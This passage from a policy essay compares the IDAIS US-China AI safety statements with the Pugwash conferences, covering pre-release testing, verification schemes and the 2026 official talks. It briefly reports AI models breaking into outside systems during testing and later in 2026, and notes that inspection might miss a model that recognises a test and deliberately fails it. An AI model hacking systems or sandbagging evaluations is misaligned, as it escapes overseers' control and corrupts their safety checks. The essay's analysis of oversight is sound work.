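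They also avoided the term "red line" in both languages and wrote about thresholds instead, although two of the five Beijing red lines cover cyberattacks and weapons. A red line forbids a system, whereas a system that reaches a London threshold goes through a procedure that it may pass. One possible reason for the change is that the signatories believed some models already had serious hacking abilities. If they had cited the Beijing line on cyberattacks, they would have had to ask whether leading companies had crossed it.

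Some of the London measures would help against both dangers. A power company that repairs its computers is better protected from both criminals and an escaped AI system, and governments need skilled testers in either case. But identity checks don't help if the model itself is the problem. The London text has no counterpart to the safety cases of Venice, the shutdown rule of Ditchley Park or the safe-by-design research of Shanghai. It also doesn't repeat the call for a new international body, but asks the leading AI countries to build their own testing capacity and share information about threats.

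The narrower subject is easier for rival governments to accept, which may be a good reason to begin there. But governments might then control who can use AI and think they have dealt with AI safety. One meeting doesn't show that IDAIS has changed direction for good, since the previous one was about deception.

### Testing before release in all four texts

All four statements demand that developers test their models before releasing them, so comparing their versions of this demand is a good way to measure how far the proposals have developed.

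| Statement | Which models | What has to happen | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, 2023 | Frontier models, with extra proof during training for the most advanced | The developer shows that the system will not cross red lines | Regulators, helped by independent auditors |
| Venice, 2024 | Stricter rules above early-warning thresholds | The developer submits a safety case | National authorities, auditors and possibly independent experts |
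| Shanghai, 2025 | Advanced models | Developers carry out safety evaluations and red-teaming, and monitor models before and after release | Third parties, according to NetEase |
| London, 2026 | Models above thresholds for hacking ability | Testing, and a delay where necessary | Not fully settled, but governments would have their own testers |

The Venice and London statements made the procedure more precise. The Venice signatories separated models that need a quick check from those that need a thorough one, so that regulators would not have to examine every model thoroughly. They also described the evidence a developer should provide. The London signatories specified a delay as a consequence short of a ban, explained what should happen during it, and said that the obligation should be legally binding. For biology, they suggested several levels of oversight, similar to the safety levels of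 laboratories that handle dangerous organisms, with early access for the authorities.

The standard that a model has to meet is nearly as vague as it was in 2023. The Venice signatories did not say how low the probability of harm must be, and the London signatories did not say how much hacking ability is too much, how long a delay may last or who can end it. The London proposal is also slightly circular, because a developer has to test a model to find out whether it has reached the threshold that makes testing compulsory. The Venice framework avoids this problem because even models below the thresholds get some testing.

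The London version is weaker than the earlier ones in two ways. First, its thresholds apply before release, whereas the scientists at Ditchley Park and in Venice also wanted checks during training. Anthropic's models broke into outside systems while the company was testing them, so a rule about release would not have covered that danger. Second, the burden of proof has moved. Under the Ditchley rule, a developer must satisfy the regulator before releasing a model, while the London rule allows release unless the model reaches a threshold and the tests give a reason to wait.

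### What Pugwash produced besides statements

Besides its public statements, Pugwash had conference papers and small technical groups. Participants who advised governments could also report privately on what they had learned, including ideas too sensitive or unfinished to publish. CISAC, a committee of the U.S. National Academy of Sciences, relied only on private reports.

A statement shows that a group agrees, and newspapers can quote it. A working paper sets out the evidence and calculations so that specialists who weren't there can check them for mistakes. Officials can learn from a private report what the objections were and which proposal the other side might accept next year.

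IDAIS has concentrated on the first of these and on meeting with officials. IDAIS says the scientists shared their research agendas in Beijing, but its page on the dialogues presents the statements and signatories without any supporting papers. In the London text, the signatories cite "controlled studies" of how much AI helps people with virology, but they don't name the studies or say how large the effect was. The only footnote in the version from Tsinghua AIR defines non-state actors. An official who wanted to check the biological warning would have to research it from scratch.

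A consensus statement also leaves out whatever the participants could not agree on. If half of the scientists in London wanted a treaty and the others wanted contracts, "legal compact" may have been a phrase that both groups could accept. A record of the disagreement, without names, would be more useful to a government that had to choose. Pugwash's summary of its 2026 workshop in Rome is close to such a record.

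### SAIF's research and its work between meetings

SAIF fills part of this gap. SAIF says it also researches AI governance, advises other non-profits and runs workshops. In March 2026, a month before the London meeting, Fynn Heide led a delegation to Tsinghua University's College of AI for discussions with Andrew Yao and a joint seminar on AI safety. Tsinghua University reports no written result, but visits like this keep people in touch between the meetings, as Pugwash's committee did.

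SAIF's research includes *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which compared 44 documents from governments and AI companies in the United States and China. Saad Siddiqui, who led the work with Lujain Ibrahim of Oxford, is a researcher at SAIF and signed the Venice and Shanghai statements. The team read the documents line by line in the original languages, marked each passage about a risk or a way of governing AI, and rated how far the two countries' positions overlapped.

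The team found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. The areas of agreement they highlight include worries about systems that are unreliable or whose workings users cannot see. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country writes for its own audience. This makes the paper a useful check on IDAIS, where a Chinese and an American scientist may sign the same sentence for different reasons.

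The evidence has limits, most of which the paper acknowledges. There were about twice as many Chinese documents as American ones. Two authors rated each overlap separately and then discussed their differences, but the team did not measure how consistently its members had marked the passages. The team collected the documents in April 2024. Much of the American position came from an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump's administration had rescinded by the time the paper appeared. Siddiqui and colleagues argue that American policy has changed less than its language, especially on technical standards and chip exports. Organizers of a dialogue based on the 2024 results would still need to check which American positions have survived.

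The paper also differs from a Pugwash working paper in that its authors list affiliations in Britain and the United States but none in China. They can describe the contents of Chinese documents, but a Chinese official has less reason to trust a comparison that no Chinese institute helped make.

### What a working group on verification would add

A small joint group could probably contribute most on verification. The Venice signatories wanted methods that would let a state check a developer's test results and, later, another state's claims, including its declarations of large training runs. The approaches they named were independent audits, software that keeps a record of what happened, and mechanisms built into AI chips. They also wanted international teams to develop these methods and try to break them. The published accounts of the Shanghai and London meetings don't mention such a team.

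In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong Ting, who took part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, thinks scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere can work out which abilities need testing, what evidence developers should provide before they deploy a system, and how outsiders can check that evidence without seeing the model's weights or trade secrets. These questions could serve as the agenda for a Pugwash-style dialogue.

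The last question is the hardest, and it suits a group of engineers better than a meeting of eminent scientists. Suppose a developer reports that its model failed every test for serious hacking ability. An inspector could run new tests on the developer's computers, so that the weights never leave the building. The developer could also record a digital fingerprint of the model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and the inspector could later compare it with the fingerprint of the released version. A working group would build this procedure, then ask its Chinese members to try to cheat an American inspector and its American members to try to cheat a Chinese one. It could then publish how often the cheating succeeded and how much confidential information leaked.

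Even a successful procedure would not reveal a second model that the developer had kept secret, or catch a model that recognised the test and deliberately failed it. The group would be useful partly because it could say exactly which claims inspectors can check, and the Shanghai signatories' "verifiable" red lines depend on knowing that.

The group would also face political obstacles. Mechanisms on chips are promising because large training runs need many chips, but the United States restricts the export of its most advanced chips to China. Chinese members would have good reason to suspect an American chip that reports on its user, and American members might need legal advice before discussing its design. Audits and software records would probably be easier to start with. Dong accepts that verification cannot remove politics from the technology, and expects disputes over where to draw red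 lines and where the test data come from.

The specialists might disagree, as American physicists did about test-ban inspections. But a working group could write down the disagreement in a form that others could test. For example, one side might expect an inspector to miss one hidden training run in ten, while the other expects one in three. That would take months of work by people who are mostly not famous, whereas IDAIS held five meetings of a few days each in its first two and a half years.

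## What effect the dialogues have had

A dialogue changes what a government does only if someone at the meeting accepts an argument, repeats it to officials at home, and persuades them to do something they would not have done anyway. The last step is the hardest to prove, because governments seldom record whose advice settled a question and people who attended a meeting are inclined to believe it mattered. Rubinson (2019), in *Pugwash literature review*, lists the conferences' privacy and the organisation's complex structure among the obstacles to research.

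Even after decades of study, people disagree about how much credit Pugwash deserves. British Pugwash (2025) writes that people widely credit the conferences with laying the foundations for at least five treaties, including those on nuclear proliferation and on biological and chemical weapons. But according to Karnofsky's summary of Rubinson's review, historians mainly associate Pugwash with two, the 1963 test ban and the 1972 missile defence treaty, and people closely involved in both negotiations credited the conferences directly.

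### The 1963 test ban

The Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibited nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed it six years after the first Pugwash conference.

By 1962 the negotiators could not agree on underground tests. The United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, while the Soviet government wanted as few foreign inspectors as possible. Bevard (1962) reported on a panel of Harvard and MIT professors who had just discussed the problem at Pugwash. One of them, the biologist Matthew Meselson, explained that the Soviet Union saw secrecy as a way to make up for having fewer missiles.

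At the London conference that September, three American and three Soviet scientists proposed getting around this by installing large numbers of sealed, unmanned instruments, or "black boxes", to record tremors. An international authority would collect and analyse the records, and would then need to ask for very few inspections.

The idea reached both governments quickly. The newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 1962) reported in November that Soviet officials had repeatedly shown interest. American officials were studying the idea, but press reports suggested that the boxes would be hard to install and protect from tampering. The idea was not entirely new, since the United States had earlier suggested unmanned stations as a supplement to staffed ones.

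The governments kept bargaining over the number of inspections. *Tim Brac Writes On Test Ban Treaties* (1984) reports that the Soviet Union eventually offered up to three a year, while the United States lowered its demand from between ten and twenty to seven. They never agreed on a number, so they left underground tests out of the treaty.

The scientists had designed the black boxes to monitor underground tests, the only kind the treaty still allowed, so the negotiators did not need them for the treaty they signed. This weakens the claim that Pugwash made the treaty possible, though the proposal may have helped indirectly by keeping the two sides talking.

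*The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats* (von Hippel, 2025), a lecture by a Princeton physicist, instead attributes the treaty to public fear of fallout, which grew after a survey of baby teeth in St. Louis drew attention to radioactive strontium. Von Hippel considers the treaty an environmental measure rather than arms control. He was speaking at a Pugwash meeting in Hiroshima, so he had no obvious reason to play down the conferences' influence.

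Governments also had their own channels. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, describes an official 1958 conference in Geneva where experts examined the main methods of detecting tests. Foreign Policy In Focus' *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons Free World* gives much of the credit to the magazine editor Norman Cousins, who travelled between Kennedy and Khrushchev from late 1962 and helped write the speech that opened the way to negotiations.

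Physics Today's *The first nuclear test ban treaty* credits Pugwash and similar groups with quietly working out proposals for a verifiable treaty. It also describes Joseph Rotblat's calculations of the fallout from a hydrogen bomb, and how press reports of such concerns led to public pressure against testing. Rotblat may have helped bring about the treaty as much through press coverage as through the conferences he organised.

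The idea behind the black boxes came up again in 1986, when Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev and had attended Pugwash conferences, invited an American non-governmental group to check that the Soviet Union had stopped nuclear testing. American seismologists set up their instruments about 200 kilometres from the test site in Kazakhstan. A treaty banning all tests opened for signature in 1996, 34 years after the London proposal.

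The proposal came from a statement that the six scientists issued at the big, formal London conference of 1962. But Dyson (1962), in *Pugwash 1962*, recalls that everyone who attended both of that year's conferences found the small August one in Cambridge far more useful. Participants may not be good judges of which meeting will matter, or perhaps six people can get something done at a conference of any size.

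### The 1972 treaty on missile defence

The case that Pugwash had an influence is stronger for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two sites each for missiles that could shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. The limit was lowered to one site each in 1974, and the treaty stayed in force until the United States withdrew in 2002.

The argument for such limits is that a missile defence can make both sides less safe. If one country builds one, the other can build enough extra warheads to overwhelm it, which is usually cheaper. In a crisis, a country with defences may also be tempted to strike first, because it would then only have to stop the missiles its rival had left. If both countries have defences, each has to fear that the other will strike first for this reason.

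*The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (Martin, 2022) examines how this argument may have reached the Soviet leadership, mostly using Matthew Evangelista's research. American scientists had worked out the argument themselves before trying to convince their Soviet colleagues. In January 1964 the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was deeply sceptical. Later that year he was more sympathetic, and two Americans who had met him before and after this change credited the informal meetings in between. Some of this persuasion took place in a smaller Soviet-American group, which, according to von Hippel, met after Pugwash conferences from 1961 to 1975.

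Soviet scientists then had opportunities to speak to Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, and to members of the commission on arms control. At a 1967 conference, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits while a Soviet military official opposed them, and political leaders noticed the disagreement. That December, Soviet officials attended a meeting of the smaller group. But there is very little evidence of what the scientists told the leadership directly. Evangelista infers that they had influence because they had connections and prestige, and because Soviet leaders came to understand the argument in the same years.

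It is also unclear whether the Soviet leaders needed persuading. They wanted an arms agreement with the United States, and they may already have concluded that missile defence didn't work. In that case they gave up almost nothing by signing the treaty. If they still had hopes for the technology, the scientists' argument was probably crucial. Evangelista believes they did, while Martin considers the two possibilities about equally likely. American officials made the same argument to Soviet leaders before and during the negotiations.

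Martin nevertheless concludes that unofficial diplomacy can have "very large effects". One reader's objection that this fits poorly with such an even split seems fair. Another reader, a doctoral student working on arms control, worried that Martin had picked a case because it succeeded. Martin replied that the study was meant to show the most a dialogue can achieve, not what a typical one does.

According to von Hippel, the public again played a large part in the United States. President Johnson approved a national missile defence system in 1967, and the army decided to put nuclear-armed interceptors in the suburbs of big cities. Residents protested, and Congress began to listen to scientists who said the system would be easy to defeat. President Nixon then traded it for limits on the Soviet system.

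The treaty came 15 years after the first conference and eight years after the Soviet delegate began to change his mind. Martin thinks the scientists succeeded because they had a "window of opportunity", when leaders already had other reasons to want what the scientists recommended.

### The same test for IDAIS

Martin grades the evidence for six claims about what unofficial dialogues can do. The table splits one claim into two and adds the public evidence for IDAIS.

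| Claim | Pugwash and missile defence, in Martin's view | IDAIS so far |
|---|---|---|
| Participants develop new policy ideas | No positive evidence | Some, such as the Venice safety framework, which built on company policies |
| Participants change their minds | Strong | None published |
| They would not have changed their minds otherwise | Weak | None published |
| Governments act on what participants tell them | Weak | One convener's claim and some similar wording |
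| Governments learn about each other's plans | No positive evidence | None published |
| Participants build relationships | Strong | Likely, since 28 of 58 signatories signed more than once |
| Participants promote solutions that both governments accept | Weak | No government has adopted a statement |

The biggest difference is in the second row. The best evidence that Pugwash had an effect is that a sceptic with access to power changed his mind. IDAIS tends to invite people who already worry about advanced AI, so it may have few sceptics to persuade. But if it did change a sceptic's mind, that could also stay secret for a long time. Evangelista published his book 35 years after the Soviet delegate changed his mind.

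It is also early. IDAIS is a little over three years old, and at that age Pugwash had no treaty to its credit either.

The most direct claim of influence comes from Ya-Qin Zhang, one of the four conveners. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* quotes him saying that the dialogues' results and statements had served as a "critical and credible source of references" for many governments' policies and regulations, including China's. Zhang could well know this, since some participants came from Chinese research institutions that advise the government, according to *A.I. Pioneers Call for Protections Against 'Catastrophic Risks'*, a New York Times report reprinted by Portside.

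But Zhang was praising his own project in the organisers' announcement, and he did not name a ministry, a regulation or any government besides China's. He was speaking in September 2024, only eleven months after the first meeting. His claim was also modest, since an official can use a statement as a reference without changing a policy. Pugwash has stronger testimony of this kind. According to Rubinson, whom Karnofsky quotes, Gorbachev told Rotblat that Pugwash scientists had been crucial in shaping his views against nuclear weapons. Gorbachev may have been saying this out of politeness, but he was describing his own decisions.

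### Looking for IDAIS in official documents

If officials had borrowed from IDAIS, its ideas might appear in their documents. Chinese leaders have taken up some of the same concerns. *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier* (Singer, 2024) reports that Premier Li Qiang and the foreign minister, Wang Yi, had called for measures to prevent a loss of human control. In July 2024, four months after the IDAIS meeting in Beijing, the Communist Party's leadership also used a major policy document to call for a regulatory body for AI safety.

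The timing fits, but the Bletchley Park summit is a simpler explanation. China had signed the summit's declaration in November 2023, and Singer notes that Chinese leaders repeatedly praised the summit. IDAIS probably had little influence on the declaration itself, because it published its first statement only the day before the summit, by which time diplomats would normally have settled most of the text.

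Xi Jinping's speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026 contains more similarities. According to Xiao, Xi called for early warning and emergency response systems, and for AI to remain "always under human control". The conference chair's statement proposed more cooperation against the misuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and international criminal networks. Three months earlier, IDAIS had made misuse by such groups its main subject in London. But diplomats have used phrases like these about many technologies for years. A Chinese policy that adopted one of IDAIS's more unusual proposals, such as spending a third of AI research budgets on safety or requiring a safety case before release, would be stronger evidence of influence. Neither proposal appears in Singer's or Xiao's account.

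China requires developers to register and test many models, as IDAIS has recommended since Ditchley Park. However, *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) describes a system that regulators had been building for four years, so they started before IDAIS existed. The system's early rules were mainly about controlling information online.

Participants in the dialogues may also influence officials by other routes. *China US launch AI dialogue*, an issue of a newsletter on AI safety in China, summarises a May 2026 essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign policy think tanks. The essay cites the International AI Safety Report on the risks of general-purpose AI. Yoshua Bengio, who convenes IDAIS, also chairs that report, but he would have written it without the dialogues.

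The Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk framework is the closest match to the Beijing red lines and covers several of the same subjects. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark found the laboratory's test results for extreme risks similar to Anthropic's. IDAIS, which the laboratory co-hosted in 2025, could plausibly have influenced the framework, but Western companies had already published similar policies that the laboratory could have followed instead.

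Outside China, Singer's 2024 article is one example of the statements' use. A month after the Venice meeting, when David Lammy, then the British foreign secretary, was about to visit Beijing, Singer suggested that Britain discuss the meeting's three proposals with China. He considered them practical and unlikely to strengthen China's military or reveal Western secrets. There is no public evidence that Lammy raised them.

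### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The idea of red lines has spread further than any other part of the IDAIS statements. On 22 September 2025 the journalist and Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations. Its signatories wanted governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, and to have the red lines in operation, with ways to enforce them, by the same date.

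*Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025) lists more than 200 prominent individuals and 70 organisations among the call's supporters. It cites international agreements on biological weapons and human cloning as precedents. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, one of the call's three main organisers, had also helped run the first IDAIS meeting. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* notes that many signatories had also signed the IDAIS red lines, including Zhang and Huang Tiejun of the Beijing Academy of AI.

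This is reasonable evidence that IDAIS helped spread the idea, although the phrase "red line" is old and the campaigners could have used it anyway. The Global Call, the larger campaign, is less specific than the Beijing scientists' list of five prohibitions because it leaves governments to choose the red lines. That probably made it easier for economists, novelists and former presidents to sign, but it postponed the hardest part of the negotiation.

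The deadline gave governments only 15 months to agree on something the campaigners had not defined, whereas the ban on atmospheric nuclear tests came six years after the first Pugwash conference. From the start, Transformer expected little progress because the Trump administration opposed most international AI rules.

In early December 2026, with less than four weeks left, no such agreement exists. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, President Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi asked that the two countries coordinate on safety, but the Chinese government's account of their meeting described no specific mechanism.

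The same meeting produced the closest thing to a red line on AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This apparent agreement covers only two countries, has no known means of enforcement, and concerns military decisions, which IDAIS has mostly not addressed. Pugwash's specialists in Rome had discussed a narrower version, for nuclear weapons, four months earlier.

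### The official talks, 2024 to 2026

The two governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Singer's 2026 article, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted an end to export controls on chips. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had agreed on the same principle, so their work matches an official commitment more closely than anything from IDAIS does. But the principle was widely accepted, so the presidents may not have got it from the dialogue.

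The talks then lapsed. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, says in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that he urged Trump's incoming team to continue them, but that the team did not seem particularly interested.

Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026, but by July their governments had announced few details. In September the two governments held what China's commerce ministry called their first AI dialogue within the trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Around the same time, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where American officials proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

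Xi visited the White House later that month. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) compares the two governments' accounts of the meeting. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a communication channel for incidents. The Chinese government wrote that the two countries "can continue their dialogue on AI" and that AI must stay under human control. The two governments used different names for the subject, although the White House said the leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

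*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue was due to meet again by November. In October the governments were discussing whether to make cooperation on AI one of the results of the Shenzhen meeting, according to *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (The Star, 2026). Apart from the understanding about military decisions, nothing specific seems to have come of this. It is also unclear whether the Shenzhen meeting counted as the promised session or officials met separately. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs are likely to take up much of the time.

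### Why the governments started talking again

One explanation for the opening in 2026 is fear of Mythos, a model Anthropic had announced in April. Its ability to carry out cyberattacks was unprecedented. Shared alarm about Mythos had prompted the quiet discussions before Trump's trip, according to officials who spoke to the newspaper that interviewed Sullivan. Sullivan said that the administration's attitude had "all changed in the past few weeks". *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) also reports that Mythos had increased concern in both countries.

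The other explanation is that years of unofficial dialogue had prepared the governments. Xiao writes that expert groups, including IDAIS, were already discussing many of the technical issues, and that the main obstacles were political. Singer thinks talks had a better chance than in 2024 partly because Chinese institutions now took extreme risks more seriously. Both have a stake in such dialogues, since Xiao is deputy director of the Tsinghua centre that runs the dialogue with Brookings, and Singer organises unofficial US-China dialogues on AI.

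Alarm over Mythos explains the timing of the Trump administration's decision to resume official talks much better than the unofficial dialogues do. The dialogues had continued since 2019 without persuading the administration, which then changed its mind within weeks of Mythos. The officials involved also gave alarm as the reason. They might not have wanted to credit a group of professors, but it would be odd for them to invent a reason that made them look unprepared.

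The London statement is weak evidence that the dialogues have influenced governments. The IDAIS scientists warned about cyberattacks in mid-April, and a month later the two presidents agreed to talk. But the scientists met in the same month that Mythos appeared, so they and the governments were probably reacting to the same news.

Unofficial dialogue could still have influenced what the governments chose to discuss. In Venice in 2024, the participants recommended that national authorities report AI incidents to each other. Gillian Hadfield, a signatory, asked the New York Times whom anyone would call if models began to improve themselves. Two years later, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, which at least partly answers her question.

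But officials could have thought of the proposed channel without IDAIS. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) notes that people often compare it to the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to set up to exchange notifications. A treasury secretary who wants to know about a cyberattack before it reaches the banks could easily think of a hotline. Crediting IDAIS would require more specific evidence, such as an official who recalls reading the statement or a draft that borrows its wording.

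### If each side thinks the other is racing

Some critics doubt that any dialogue can do much while the two countries are competing to build the most powerful AI. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, says that without information about the other country's precautions, leaders "will understandably assume the worst", namely that their rival has given up safety to win. Each then has a reason to go faster. He thinks binding agreements are probably impossible for now.

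Suspicion is common on both sides. Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator, told Semafor in May that he was not sure China was a trustworthy partner and thought talks would probably lead to intellectual property theft. According to a column in Jewish World Review, the challenge in China is persuading officials that "AI safety" is not another name for holding the country back. After Shenzhen, Bessent praised the agreement on military AI but said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

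Arguments made for dialogue in one country can make it less appealing in the other. Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat, told an audience in San Francisco that the United States should keep talking because it learns where Chinese AI is going and where its vulnerabilities are, knowledge it would need to exploit them. This argument may persuade a sceptic in Washington, but it would also give a Chinese official who read it a good reason to send someone who knows very little.

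Sheehan suggests expecting less from dialogue. He wants each country to make its own AI safer for its own reasons, and to use dialogue to exchange testing methods and learn what the other is doing. He does not think this requires trust. The Americans need not believe Chinese officials who say they take a risk very seriously, but several hours of detailed questions will usually show whether the officials have thought about it. He would share a technique even with an adversary if it made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable. But he would leave the talks if China treated safety as something to trade for chips, because he doubts that anyone can do such difficult work as a half-hearted concession.

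Sheehan's approach helps more with ignorance of the danger than with competition. A Chinese official who fully understands the danger may still go ahead because he expects the Americans to do so. Seeing the Americans' precautions could reassure him, or show him that they are taking as many risks as he feared. Sheehan accepts that his approach may not be enough.

Another reply is that dialogues work out ideas in advance, so that officials can use them when politics allows. The missile defence treaty fits this well, as Soviet scientists had known the argument for years when their leaders became interested in a deal. The black box proposal went unused for much longer. Both proposals were specific enough for officials to use, whereas the Beijing red lines would first need definitions. This reply is hard to disprove, because supporters of a dialogue without results can always say that the right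 moment has not come.

In 2026 governments adopted some of the ideas discussed in the dialogues. They agreed to talk and to report incidents to each other, but Lonergan notes that their arrangements include no enforcement or verification. They also left out a duty on companies to tell governments about their models, which IDAIS had asked for since 2023. Al-Sayed thinks a channel between governments is pointless unless they also regulate the companies. Private companies hold the most advanced AI, whereas governments had their own nuclear weapons and knew when something had gone wrong with them. The US government learned of some of the year's break-ins by AI models only when the companies reported them.
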